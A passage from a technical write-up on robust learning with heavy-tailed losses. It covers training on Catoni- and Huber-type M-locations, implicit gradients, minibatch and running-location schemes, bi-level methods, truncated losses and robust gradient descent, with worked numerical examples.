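When b ≥ 20/3, every loss lies within b of the estimate for every h, so Huber's M-location equals the average loss and the objective is flat. Smooth penalties only approximate this behavior. Holland (2023) notes that the smooth Huber penalty, multiplied by b², is close to x²/2 when b is large.

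It is possible to bound the hump in general. Catoni's condition implies that ψ(x) differs from x by at most x²/2, and Huber's ψ has the same property. Summing over the sample and arguing as in the proof of Catoni's bound, one finds that the distance between θ̂(h) and R_n(h) is at most d, where d is the smaller solution of

d = (s² + d²)/(2b)

and s² is the sample variance of the model's losses. This requires s to be at most b. If s is much smaller than b, then d is about s²/(2b). When the losses are convex in h, so is R_n(h), and an objective that stays within d of a convex function can exceed the average of its values at two points by at most 2d halfway between them. For n = 1000, s = 1 and b = 8.5, the hump is at most 0.12. With Catoni's choice of b, which grows as the square root of n, this limit shrinks at the same rate as the statistical error.

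A hump of 0.12 could still stop gradient descent, and the bound holds only for models whose sample variance is moderate. When model A of the first section has a single loss of 1000 among 1000 data points, its sample standard deviation is about 32, far above b = 8.5, so the bound does not apply to it. Robust training is meant for samples like this one. When the bound is tight, the M-location is close to the average loss, and there is little reason to prefer it to ERM. If the scale is chosen to resist contamination, it does not grow with n, so more data does not remove the hump.

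### How researchers describe the difficulty

Holland's 2020 paper calls the optimisation "both costly and difficult" and the design and study of learning algorithms that minimise M-locations "highly intractable". The 2023 paper considers Sun's version, with θ and b both inside the inner problem, and calls the bi-level programme "not computationally congenial" for large-scale machine learning. Fang and colleagues write that the computation "could be extremely prohibitive" when the class of models is large. They still propose gradient-based algorithms that use the implicit gradient, the subject of the next section, but prove only that the iterates approach a local optimum of the M-location.

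The excess risk bounds of Brownlees and colleagues may therefore not cover the model that a training algorithm finds. They hold for the model with the smallest M-location in the whole class, or for one whose M-location is almost as small. A local optimum may be neither, like the point h = 1 in the modified example, and the bounds then don't apply to it.

How much this matters depends on the model. For linear and logistic regression, ERM is a convex problem with reliable solvers, and a robust objective loses that advantage. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so even ERM is not guaranteed to find the best model. The same is true of k-means, where Brownlees and colleagues note that the ordinary problem of finding the best cluster centres is computationally prohibitive. Their large gains in clustering came from an iterative algorithm that is not guaranteed to reach the global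 minimum.

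## Computing the gradient through the inner minimisation

Gradient descent on the M-location needs the gradient of θ̂(h) with respect to the model's parameters. There is no formula for θ̂(h) to differentiate, but it satisfies the equation

ψ(u_1) + … + ψ(u_n) = 0, where u_i = (L_i(h) − θ̂(h))/b,

for every model h. The left-hand side stays at zero as the parameters change, so its gradient is zero too. Write ψ′ for the derivative of ψ and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. The chain rule, after multiplication by b, gives

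ψ′(u_1)(∇L_1 − ∇θ̂) + … + ψ′(u_n)(∇L_n − ∇θ̂) = 0.

The same ∇θ̂ appears in every term, so one division isolates it:

∇θ̂ = ν_1∇L_1 + … + ν_n∇L_n, where ν_i = ψ′(u_i) / [ψ′(u_1) + … + ψ′(u_n)].

This is the implicit gradient, and Fang and colleagues build two training algorithms on it. The weights ν_i always sum to 1, and if ψ never decreases, they are never negative. The gradient of the M-location is then a weighted average of the individual examples' gradients. With ψ(x) = x, every weight is 1/n, which gives the ordinary gradient of the average loss.

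### What the weights do

In the earlier example of nine losses of 1 and one loss of 101, Huber's ψ with b = 5 gives θ̂ = 1.56. The nine small losses lie about 0.1b from the estimate, where ψ′ = 1. The large one lies almost 20b away, where ψ′ = 0, so each small loss gets weight 1/9 in the gradient and the large one gets none.

The large loss still raises the estimate from 1 to 1.56, but it doesn't affect the direction of the step. If the losses are squared errors, their gradients with respect to the prediction have size 2 for a loss of 1 and about 20 for a loss of 101. In ordinary training, that example would supply more than half the total gradient.

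The table shows ψ′ for examples at several distances from the estimate. Only the ratios matter, since the weights must sum to 1.

| Influence function | Distance 0 | b/2 | b | 3b | 10b | 100b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth Huber | 1 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Catoni, narrowest | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
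| Catoni, widest | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.020 |

(At exactly b, Huber's ψ has a corner, and the table gives the slope on the inner side.)

With Catoni's widest ψ, the ten losses have an M-location of 4.09, and the large loss gets a weight of 1.2 percent instead of 10 percent. Its squared-error gradient is ten times as large as each of the others, so it contributes about as much to the step as one ordinary example. Still larger losses contribute less, because the weight falls as 1/L while the gradient of a squared error grows only as √L.

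A weight of zero is useful when the example is a fluke, but it also lets training increase that example's loss unchecked. The three-point example of the previous section has losses 10h, 0 and 10 − 10h. At h = 0.75 with b = 1, the M-location is 2.5, and only the third loss lies within b of it. The implicit gradient is therefore the gradient of that loss alone, −10, so gradient descent raises h. Each step increases the first loss, whose weight stays at zero.

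### One number in place of an inverse Hessian

Other bi-level problems are much harder to differentiate. Liu and Luo (2025), in *Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, restate the general formula. For an outer objective f(x, y) and an inner function g(x, y), where y is always set to the minimiser of g, the gradient with respect to x is

∇_x f − ∇²_xy g · (∇²_yy g)^(−1) · ∇_y f.

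The Hessian ∇²_yy g contains the second derivatives of g with respect to y. In problems such as hyperparameter tuning, y can be all the parameters of a neural network. With a million parameters, the Hessian has 10^12 entries, so methods avoid inverting it directly. They either approximate the product of its inverse with a vector or reformulate the problem so that they need only first derivatives.

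For the M-location, y is the single number θ and f is θ itself, so ∇_x f = 0 and ∇_y f = 1. The Hessian is the sum of the ψ′(u_i) divided by b², and the mixed derivative is minus the sum of the ψ′(u_i)∇L_i divided by b². The general formula reduces to the weighted average above.

In practice, a program computes the n losses, finds θ̂ by bisection, evaluates the weights, and runs an ordinary backward pass on the weighted sum of the losses, treating the weights as constants. It never computes a second derivative of the network.

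### When the division fails

The formula is undefined if every ψ′(u_i) is zero. Suppose the losses are 0 and 100, and ψ is Huber's with b = 1. Any θ from 1 to 99 is a solution, because the two ψ values are −1 and 1 and cancel. Strictly inside that range, both losses are more than b from θ, so both ψ′ values are zero and the formula gives 0/0.

Picking one solution by convention gives a gradient, but the gradient depends on the convention. The lower end of the range is the smaller loss plus 1, so it depends only on that loss. Fang and colleagues choose the median of the solutions, which here is the midpoint, 50. It changes with the average of the two losses.

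A strictly increasing ψ, such as Catoni's widest, gives a unique solution. For losses of 0 and 100, θ̂ = 50 and ψ′ = 0.039 at both points, so the weights are equal. The division works, but the denominator is small, and bounds in the theory of bi-level optimisation get worse as the denominator shrinks. Liu and Luo assume that the inner problem is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some μ > 0. With finite-variance noise, their bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows as the eleventh power of ℓ/μ, where ℓ bounds the steepness and curvature of the functions involved.

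The difficulty is rare with Catoni's b. When δ = 0.001, at most about 14 losses are expected to lie further than b from the mean, however large n is (see the earlier section on M-estimators), so the denominator is a sizeable fraction of n. The difficulty is more likely when b is small compared with the spread of the losses, or when the sample is a tiny minibatch.

### Solving again or updating

Each iteration of Fang and colleagues' simpler algorithm uses the whole sample to solve for θ̂ at the current parameters, compute the weighted gradient, and take a step. They note that Mathieu and Minsker used a similar scheme.

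Their other algorithm, double-weighted gradient descent, avoids solving the equation at each step. After a step from h to h_new, it updates the location by

θ_new = θ + ν_1[L_1(h_new) − L_1(h)] + … + ν_n[L_n(h_new) − L_n(h)].

The update uses the same weights as the gradient. The implicit gradient measures how θ̂ responds to small changes in the losses, so the weighted sum of the loss changes approximates the change in θ̂. Suppose that in the nine-and-one example a step lowers the nine small losses to 0.9 and the large one to 95. The update lowers θ from 1.56 to 1.46, which is exactly the new M-location.

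The update is wrong when the weights change during the step. If the large loss had fallen from 101 to 3, it would have come within b of the others, and the true M-location would be the plain average, 1.11. The update would give 1.46, because the large loss had weight zero when the step began. From then on every weight is 1/10, so the update follows changes in the average correctly but keeps the error of 0.35. With Huber's ψ and b = 5 this error is harmless, since all ten losses stay within b of either value, but the update does not correct errors that build up.

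The convergence theorem reflects this weakness. It says that, with a small enough constant step size γ, the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the M-location has norm at most ϱ within

θ̂(h_0)/(γϱ²)

steps, where h_0 is the initial model, with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The guarantee holds only for ϱ above a floor. If b grows as n^(1/p), where p is the order of the finite moment, the floor is of order

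(√d · log n / n)^(1/3)

for a model with d parameters. Ignoring constants, the floor is about 0.42 for d = 400 and n = 2000, and about 0.05 for n = 2,000,000. A thousand times more data thus makes it about eight times smaller. The floor vanishes for large n as long as d is much smaller than (n/log n)², so the model may have more parameters than there are data points.

The theorem guarantees a point where the gradient is small, which may be a poor local minimum such as h = 1 in the modified example of the previous section. The journal version also requires ψ to be twice differentiable, with slope at least 1/2 near zero and exactly zero far away. Neither function used in the experiments satisfies all of these conditions, because Catoni's widest ψ never becomes flat and the narrowest has a kink where it becomes flat.

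Except on small models, the update saves little time because bisection takes little compute. Solving the equation again at each step amounts to ordinary gradient descent on θ̂, which has no such floor when θ̂ is smooth.

### Simulations and a small network

Fang and colleagues first tested the algorithm that solves for θ̂ at every step, with Catoni-type influence functions, on linear regression with 2 to 32 coefficients and symmetric Pareto noise. They ran each setting 50 times, with 2000 data points per run in the journal version, and measured how far the fitted coefficients were from the true ones. They compared the algorithm with ordinary gradient descent, a version that dropped large gradient entries, and a version that robustly estimated each coordinate of the gradient. Training on the M-location did best when the tails were heavy, and the narrowest ψ was more robust than the widest.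 Training on the M-location also beat the geometric-median approach, which splits the data into subsets, fits a model to each, and picks the fit closest to the others.

These tests measure how well a method recovers the coefficients more than how well it minimises risk. The preprint defines the noise with tail exponents between 0.5 and 2, and the journal version defines them as one higher. Under either definition, the squared error has infinite expectation in most settings, so there is no finite risk to minimise. The true coefficients are still well defined because the noise is symmetric. A method that ignores extreme errors does well under these conditions, but it might not do well with skewed noise, where extreme errors carry information about the mean.

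In the contamination test, the clean data had Gaussian noise, and the experimenters replaced between 5 and 40 percent of the responses with pure Pareto noise. The weights help explain why a method tuned for heavy tails can cope with this. Earlier, contaminating 1 percent of the data shifted the M-location by an amount that grew with b. If the bad points stay more than b away from the estimate for every model considered, the shift is nearly the same for all the models, so it hardly affects which one has the smallest M-location. With a bounded ψ, these points also get no weight in the gradient. The danger is that b is large enough for moderately bad points to count as ordinary ones.

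For k-means, they took one robust gradient step for each cluster centre and then reassigned the data points, repeating both steps until convergence. They varied the number of clusters from 2 to 6, the tail exponent from 0.5 to 3.5 and the contaminated fraction from 5 to 40 percent, and reached the same conclusion as for regression.

The neural network test used double-weighted gradient descent to train a two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units on one of three functions of a single input: sin x, e^x·sin x or x²·cos x. The training data were 2000 points between −π and π with Pareto noise, and the test measured the average distance from the true function at 100 new points. It compared the method with plain gradient descent, gradient descent with steps of normalised length, and gradient descent on losses capped at a fixed level.

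Fang and colleagues report in the preprint that the double-weighted method achieved the lowest prediction error, but in the journal version they describe its errors only as "good". They also changed how they chose the scale b. In the preprint, they set it to the 95th percentile of the initial losses. In the journal version, they chose it by grid search over eight multiples of that value, covering a 400-fold range. The percentile rule alone was probably not reliable enough.

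The running times for the three functions were 1.34, 1.31 and 1.28 times those of plain gradient descent, with standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.18.

### Is the nested problem impractical?

These timings are relevant to a recurring concern in the literature about computation. Holland considered minimising M-locations computationally demanding and difficult, and *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) calls computation the "chief limitation" of the approach. The survey suggests using M-locations to evaluate models and training on a more convenient objective.

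If "costly" refers to a single step, the claim does not hold up, because an extra 30 percent is modest and probably an overestimate for larger models. The additional work is a handful of operations on each loss value, regardless of the number of parameters, whereas computing the losses and gradients takes more work as the network grows. This network has only a few hundred parameters if it has a single hidden layer, so the additional work makes up an unusually large share of each step.

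Others have also found the computation manageable for simple models. Mathieu and Minsker studied a version of their block-based objective that uses every possible block of a given size instead of one fixed division of the data. With 1000 data points and blocks of 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 blocks. Mathieu and Minsker do not need the exact value of the objective, and they report that gradient descent was very efficient in simulations of least-squares and logistic regression.

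The scikit-learn-extra documentation page *Robust algorithms for Regression, Classification and Clustering* describes software for linear models and clustering that alternates between re-estimating the weight of each example and taking one step of a standard optimiser. With Huber weights, it needs computation of the same order as the underlying method. According to the page, the robust version is no better than the ordinary one on data already cleaned of outliers.

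The paper makes a stronger claim about scale. The timing ratio of 1.3 is relative to full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, and practically nobody trains large networks that way. Whether the method can scale depends on whether it works with minibatches. The timing also doesn't address local minima. Fang and colleagues leave tests on large deep learning models to future work, and a network with 128 hidden units cannot show how the method behaves on them.

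### Why small minibatches undo the robustness

Computing the M-location and the weights within each minibatch, the obvious approach, fails completely with a batch of one. The M-location is then the loss itself, so the weight is 1 however extreme the loss is, and the algorithm reduces to ordinary SGD.

With two examples and an odd, strictly increasing ψ, the M-location is the midpoint of the two losses. Both losses are equally far from it, so each gets weight 1/2, as in ordinary training. With Huber's ψ, the denominator is zero if the two losses are more than 2b apart.

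The next table gives the average weight of the large loss over all possible minibatches of each size, using the nine-and-one example with Catoni's widest ψ and b = 5.

| Batch size | Chance that the batch contains the large loss | Its weight when present | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 10 (all the data) | 100% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

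Quite small batches recover most of the robustness. A batch of five already reduces the weight from 10 percent to less than 2 percent. The weight still differs from its full-data value, and longer training will not close the gap, because SGD with these weights approximately minimises a different objective, the average M-location of random minibatches. The difference is worse when extreme losses are common enough for several to land in one small batch, because they can then outnumber the ordinary ones.

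Large batches are one solution, and practitioners often use them anyway. But memory limits batch size, and if only a few examples fit at a time, the model would lose most of the protection.

### A running location

The bias arises because we compute both θ and the weights from the same minibatch. If θ is carried over from earlier steps, we can judge whether an example's loss is extreme without using the rest of the minibatch.

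For a fixed θ, the average pull is an ordinary average over the data, so minibatches estimate it without bias. It is positive when θ is too low and negative when θ is too high. One can therefore move θ a little in the direction of the pull on every minibatch:

θ ← θ + a·b·(minibatch average of ψ((L_i − θ)/b)).

The model takes its own step with weights that use the current θ:

h ← h − η·(minibatch average of ψ′((L_i − θ)/b)·∇L_i).

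Here a and η are step sizes. The second update omits the denominator of the implicit gradient, which is a positive number shared by all examples, so the omission changes the length of the step but not its direction. Given θ and h, both updates are unbiased for any batch size. At a fixed point of the θ update, the average pull is zero, so θ equals θ̂(h).

Suppose the loss of 101 now arrives in a batch of one, with θ = 1.56, b = 5 and a = 0.01. Under Huber's ψ its weight is zero, so the model does not change. The running location rises by 0.01 × 5 × 1 = 0.05, whereas a plain running average with the same step size would have risen by about 1.

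An easy mistake in the second update is to run gradient descent on the inner sum over h and θ together, which multiplies ∇L_i by ψ instead of ψ′. An extreme loss would then get the largest weight, and losses below θ would get negative weight, so training would raise them. In the previous section, this joint minimisation gave three losses of 100 a lower objective value than losses of 1, 2 and 3.

The running θ lags behind the losses as they change. If they fall by 0.001 per step and a = 0.01, the lag is about 0.1, which is harmless when b is 5. A sudden rise does more harm, because Huber's ψ gives zero weight to any loss more than b above θ. If one bad step raises all the losses by 30, the model stops learning while θ climbs by 0.05 per step, and the losses take about 500 steps to come back within range. Starting θ at zero when the initial losses are large has the same effect. A robust estimate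 from one large batch is a safer start, and with a ψ that has no flat ends, such as Catoni's widest, learning never stops entirely.

The running θ has an advantage over double-weighted gradient descent because an error in θ produces a correction that reduces it. The double-weighted update adds up changes, so it keeps every past error.

### Stochastic bi-level methods for heavy-tailed noise

This scheme is a simple case of two-timescale stochastic approximation (TTSA), which updates the inner and outer variables together using noisy gradients. The inner step size shrinks more slowly than the outer one, so the inner variable can track its solution as the outer variable changes. The usual analysis assumes that the gradient noise has finite variance, but three papers from 2025 and 2026 relax this assumption.

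*Distribution-Aware Robust Bilevel Optimization* (Li, Xuan and Carbone, 2026) modifies the inner update of TTSA. Its method, RQ-TTSA, shortens any new inner gradient whose size exceeds a quantile of the stored sizes of recent ones. If the noise has a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2, the smallest expected squared gradient norm over T steps is of order T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)), which is T^(−1/4) for p = 2 and T^(−1/5) for p = 1.5. In a synthetic problem where 15 percent of the inner gradients had impulsive noise, plain TTSA was unstable, with large transient spikes. RQ-TTSA reached a final loss of 1.545, compared with 1.604 for a method that scales its steps by the gradient norm, and added about 2.7 percent overhead. The other tests were mostly small, such as image classification on Fashion-MNIST and a simulated lunar lander.

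For an M-location with bounded ψ, clipping the inner gradient is unnecessary, because that gradient is the pull ψ, which is already limited. Heavy-tailed noise can still enter through the model's update, where ∇L_i appears. Examples with extreme losses get little weight there, but an example can have an extreme gradient without an extreme loss, as with the logistic loss at w = 0.

Liu and Luo's method handles both levels. It runs many clipped steps on the inner problem for every outer step, then moves the outer variable a fixed distance in the direction of its estimated gradient, so that one very large gradient cannot move the model far. It needs on the order of ε^(−(4p−2)/(p−1)) gradient evaluations to bring the gradient norm down to ε, so halving ε takes 64 times as many evaluations when p = 2 and 256 times as many when p = 1.5.

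Part of that computation comes from avoiding the Hessian. Liu and Luo replace the bi-level problem with a penalised one that needs only first derivatives. Among the finite-variance methods they list, one that uses second derivatives needs only order ε^(−4) evaluations, so halving ε takes 16 times as many. When training on an M-location, the second derivative is a single average of ψ′, so there is no reason to avoid it.

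Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Nonconvex Decentralized Stochastic Bilevel Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, consider data spread over several machines that exchange updates with their neighbours. They normalise every update without clipping, and they avoid an inner loop, which they regard as a substantial computational burden. They also replace strong convexity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires only that the squared slope of the inner function be at least a fixed multiple of its height above the minimum.

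The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition suits M-estimators whose ψ is flat at the ends. For losses of 0 and 100 with b = 1, the inner sum is flat between 1 and 99, so it is not strongly convex, but it satisfies the condition on any bounded range of θ. When the inner problem has several solutions, Zhang and colleagues' formulation takes the one with the smallest outer objective. Here that is θ = 1, which matches the convention of taking the lower end.

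All three methods address general problems with large inner variables, and their guarantees concern points with a small gradient. These guarantees support the idea that inner and outer updates can run together under heavy-tailed noise, but they do not show how well the resulting model predicts.

### How the scale should change as losses fall

Catoni's b is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses, which usually shrinks during training. Suppose typical losses fall from around 10 to 0.1 while b stays at 10. Late in training, Huber's ψ still gives full weight to a loss of 9, which is 90 times the typical value, though it gives none to a loss of 1000. If b is instead suited to the end of training, most early losses get no weight and the model stalls.

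Changing b also changes the objective. In the nine-and-one example, θ̂ = 1 + b/9, so reducing b from 5 to 1 lowers the M-location from 1.56 to 1.11 even if the model stays the same. Measuring progress therefore requires a fixed b.

If b is a function of the model, the implicit gradient gains a term:

∇θ̂ = (ν_1∇L_1 + … + ν_n∇L_n) − (ν_1u_1 + … + ν_nu_n)·∇b.

In the nine-and-one example, the second bracket is −1/9, so the extra term is ∇b/9 and training would also tend to reduce b. If b comes from the sample standard deviation, the largest loss dominates ∇b and regains some of its lost influence. The simplest remedy is to recompute b occasionally but treat it as a constant in the gradient, which ignores the model's effect on the scale.

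For the gradient, the standard deviation is a reasonable basis for b, even though extreme losses inflate it. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) analyses an estimator that uses the sample standard deviation in place of the unknown true one. Suppose one loss lies at distance D above n − 1 equal losses. The sample standard deviation is about D/√n, and Catoni's formula with δ = 0.001 gives b = D/3.7 for any n. The extreme loss is always more than 3b away, so Huber's ψ gives it weight zero. With n = 1000, the same holds for up to 13 equally extreme losses. At 14, b is large enough to give them all full weight. This is sensible under heavy tails, where a loss that occurs 14 times in 1000 is a real part of the expected loss.

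Sun's joint estimate adapts more smoothly. Holland proves that, for a given θ, the best b² is at most 1/(2β) times the average squared deviation of the losses from θ. It is at least 1/(4β) times the same average with the squared deviation counted as zero for every loss further than b from θ. If training halves all the losses, θ̂ and b halve too, with β unchanged.

This estimate can also be computed from minibatches. The estimate's b makes the average of 1 − 1/√(1 + u_i²) equal to β, so one can raise b slightly when the minibatch average is above β and lower it when it is below. The inner variables are now θ and b, so the Hessian is a 2-by-2 matrix, which is still trivial to invert if one wants the exact gradient.

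The threshold can also be set from quantiles of the losses. scikit-learn-extra estimates its Huber scale from the interquartile range, which a few extreme losses cannot inflate, and RQ-TTSA takes its threshold from a rolling window. Both adapt to falling losses, but a fixed quantile discounts the same fraction of the data at any sample size, so with skewed losses it has the same lasting bias as Huber's fixed threshold. Catoni's method discounts about 14 losses at most, so at n = 100,000 the matching quantile would be about the 99.986th percentile, which a short window cannot estimate. The convergence theorem for RQ-TTSA assumes a threshold that keeps growing with the number of steps, whereas a fixed quantile of a stable distribution levels off. Raising the quantile level during training, as RQ-TTSA's schedule allows, would reduce this mismatch.

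Median of means needs no b, which van Parys and Zwart count among its advantages over Catoni's estimator. The M-location is the average loss of the median block, and its gradient is the average gradient of that block. The block averages fall as the losses fall, so nothing needs retuning. However, each step uses the gradient of only one block, so with 20 blocks it uses a twentieth of the data whose losses it computed.

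## Truncating each loss or each gradient instead

Computing an M-location requires solving an inner problem for each model considered during training. Two groups of methods use the same influence functions without a nested objective. One applies ψ to each loss separately and averages the results. The other still minimises the ordinary risk but replaces the average gradient with a robust estimate of the expected gradient.

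### Truncated losses

The first group chooses a scale b and minimises

T(h) = (b/n) [ψ(L_1(h)/b) + … + ψ(L_n(h)/b)].

Zhang and Zhou study objectives of this form, as do Xu and co-authors in separate work. With Huber's ψ and non-negative losses, T(h) is the average of the losses, each capped at b. Each data point contributes its own term, so a random minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and ordinary SGD can minimise T.

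T(h) is the average pull r(θ) from the proof of Catoni's bound, evaluated at θ = 0. For any fixed θ, r(θ) estimates μ − θ, where μ is the risk of the model, so r(0) estimates μ itself. At θ = 0 the two bounds on r(θ) combine into one. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|T(h) − μ| ≤ E[L²]/(2b) + b·log(1/δ)/n.

The first term bounds the bias. At a general θ, its numerator is v + (μ − θ)², where v is the variance of the losses. The M-location is close to μ, so the numerator there is close to v. At θ = 0, the numerator is v + μ² = E[L²], the second moment, and the best b gives an error bound of √(2·E[L²]·log(1/δ)/n).

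Suppose the losses have mean 10 and variance 1, so their second moment is 101. For n = 1000 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 1.18, ten times the M-location's bound of 0.118. The best b is also ten times larger, at about 85, because it depends on the size of the losses as well as their spread.

Truncation loses much less in squared-error regression. If the model is correct and its errors have kurtosis κ, the truncated bound is wider than the M-location's by a factor of √(κ/(κ − 1)). The bound is 22 percent wider for Gaussian errors, where κ = 3, and the difference shrinks for heavier tails. Dropping θ therefore widens the bound only slightly in many heavy-tailed problems, provided b suits the second moment.

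Truncation also simplifies the theory. The difference between two models' values of T is an average of independent terms, so chaining applies directly. Brownlees and colleagues had to fix the location at θ₀ in their proof to get this property, whereas truncated training already fixes it at zero.

### What a constant shift does

If we again take nine losses of 1 and one loss of 101 and cap each loss at 5, the truncated objective is 1.4. Its gradient weights the nine small losses equally and gives the large one no weight, as the gradient of the M-location does.

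Adding 100 to every loss changes neither the ranking of the models by risk nor the gradient of any example. But it puts all ten losses above the cap, so the truncated objective is 5 for this model and every model near it, its gradient is zero, and training stops. The M-location rises by exactly 100, from 1.56 to 101.56, and its gradient stays the same.

The failure is less severe when the influence function has no flat ends. With Catoni's widest ψ and b = 5, the large loss's share of the total weight rises from 1.1 percent before the shift to 5.4 percent after it, while the ordinary examples' contributions to the step shrink about tenfold. In the M-location's gradient, the large loss's share is 1.2 percent both before and after the shift.

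Any cap between 101 and 201 would restore the original behaviour, but the user would have to know where the ordinary losses lie, and these shift during training. The location θ provides this information. Truncated training is the running-location scheme of the previous section with θ fixed at zero.

Removing the inner problem does not make the objective convex either. In the three-point example with losses 10h, 0 and 10 − 10h, capping each loss at 1 gives an objective of 1/3 at h = 0 and h = 1, and 2/3 for every h from 0.1 to 0.9, so gradient descent that starts strictly inside this interval never moves. The M-location with b = 1 also has two minima, but it slopes down towards them.

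In the network test of Fang and colleagues, capped losses gave a higher prediction error than the M-location, at least according to the preprint.

### Robust losses as weighted losses

Researchers in robotics, computer vision and deep learning have long used truncated losses to deal with outliers, usually without reference to Catoni. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) brings the work in these fields together by rewriting training on a truncated loss as training on a weighted loss.

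The cap shows how this works. For any loss L, min(L, c) is the smallest value of

u·L + c·(1 − u)

over weights u between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 costs L and a weight of 0 costs c, so the better choice is 1 for losses below c and 0 for losses above it. One can therefore minimise over the model and the weights together. With the weights fixed, this is ordinary training on weighted examples. With the model fixed, the best weights follow from a formula. The same construction works for any smooth concave truncation σ with slope 1 at zero, and the best weight is then the slope σ′(L).

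The idea goes back to a 1996 result by Black and Rangarajan, which turns a robust problem into weighted least squares. That suits vision problems, where the basic quantity is a measurement error, but for a classifier it would mean minimising the squared cross-entropy. Talak and colleagues modify the result to use the loss without squaring it.

Their algorithm alternates between the two steps and also adjusts c during training, treating each weight as the probability that its example is genuine, so the user does not have to choose c by hand. In one demonstration, they corrupt 80 percent of the training pixels and still reconstruct the scene. But they target only the loss on the clean examples, so the analysis covers contamination but not heavy tails.

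Their framework includes the loss 1 − p, used for classification with wrong labels, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. In terms of the cross-entropy r = −log p, this loss is 1 − e^(−r), a truncation with scale 1. Earlier work by Ghosh and co-authors shows that, under assumptions about the label errors, the same model minimizes this loss with and without the errors if the fraction of wrong labels is below 1 − 1/K for K classes; cross-entropy does not have this property.

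This loss gives each example a weight of e^(−r), which equals p. An untrained classifier gives each class a probability of about 1/K, so with 1000 classes every example starts with a weight of about 0.001. This is a practical case of the shift example, since the initial losses are near log 1000 ≈ 6.9 and the scale is 1. With the truncation c·(1 − e^(−r/c)) and c = 5, the starting weight is 0.25.

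Talak and colleagues also object to the definition of robustness behind such results. It compares the best model under the true distribution with outliers to the best model under the one without them, and ignores the effects of fitting to a finite sample. By that standard, squared error counts as robust to any outliers with mean zero, even though a single outlier can ruin a fit on real data.

### Robust gradient descent

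The other group of methods applies a robust mean estimator to the individual gradients and uses the result for each training step. This works because the gradient of the risk is a mean, ∇R(h) = E[∇L(h)]. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the gradients, so the shift that stops training on truncated losses has no effect here.

This approach also needs weaker assumptions for squared loss. The M-location requires the loss to have finite variance, so the errors must have a finite fourth moment. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error times the input, so its variance involves only the square of the error. Theory for robust gradients can therefore cover errors with tail exponents between 2 and 4, which the theorem of Brownlees and colleagues does not cover.

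Holland and Ikeda (2017), in *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent*, apply an M-estimator to each coordinate. For a model with d parameters, the j-th entry of the estimated gradient is the θ that minimises

ρ((∇_jL_1 − θ)/s_j) + … + ρ((∇_jL_n − θ)/s_j), with s_j = σ̂_j·√(n/log(2/δ)),

where σ̂_j is a rough robust estimate of the spread in that coordinate. This is Catoni's scale up to constants. With n = 500 and δ = 0.005, it is about nine times the estimated spread. Their influence function, ψ(x) = 2·arctan(e^x) − π/2, levels off at about 1.57.

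Each step thus requires solving d one-dimensional problems, plus another d to find the spreads, whereas the M-location requires solving only one. The same example can have a different weight in each coordinate, so in general the estimated direction is not the gradient of any function. The method targets the ordinary risk, but no single computable quantity decreases as it runs.

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, treat the gradient as one vector. They split the data into about 3.5·log(1/δ) blocks, or 25 for δ = 0.001, average the gradients in each block, and take the geometric median of the averages. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the others, so a few blocks with wild averages cannot drag it far. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients and tr(Σ) is the sum of its d variances, then with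 probability at least 1 − δ the error of this estimate is at most

11·√(tr(Σ)·log(1.4/δ)/n).

The constant in the bound is large. With 100 parameters, a variance of 1 in each coordinate and n = 10,000, the bound is 2.96 at δ = 0.001, compared with 3.16 from Chebyshev's inequality for the plain average. At δ = 0.000001, the bound is 4.1 and Chebyshev's is 100.

### What the guarantees require

Both papers prove their main results for strongly convex risks. Each exact gradient step then brings the model closer to the optimum by a constant factor, which stops small errors in the gradient from building up. Holland and Ikeda prove that, for smooth losses whose gradients have bounded variance in every coordinate, the excess risk after T steps is at most of order

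c^T + d·(log(d/δ) + d·log n)/n

for some c below 1, with probability at least 1 − δ. The second term contains d²·log n/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000 that is about 0.09, while the familiar rate d/n would be 0.001.

The extra factor of d arises because every step reuses the same data. The model at step 20 depends on the sample, so the proof has to guarantee accurate gradients at all parameter settings simultaneously, and the number of settings to check grows exponentially with d. Prasad and colleagues avoid the problem by using a fresh batch of n/T examples at every step. For linear regression, their method comes within a distance of order

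√(d·log(T/δ)·T/n)

of the true coefficients. They assume only that the noise has a finite variance and the inputs have bounded fourth moments. The number of steps T needs to grow only as log n, so the loss from splitting the data is modest. They regard the splitting as a convenience for the proof.

Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, combine the same geometric median with Nesterov's momentum, which uses the previous step to speed up the next one. For linear regression with a strongly convex risk, the error rate stays at √(d/n), and the number of steps falls only by constant factors because plain gradient descent already converges exponentially fast.

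Without strong convexity, the bounds for robust gradient descent contain a factor of (1 + λα)^T, according to Holland (2020) in *Better scalability under potentially heavy-tailed feedback*. Here λ measures the smoothness of the loss, α is the step size and T is the number of steps. With λα = 0.1, a hundred steps give a factor of nearly 14,000. The problem may lie in the proof rather than the method, but it leaves robust gradient descent without a useful guarantee for many large models.

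### The cost of a step

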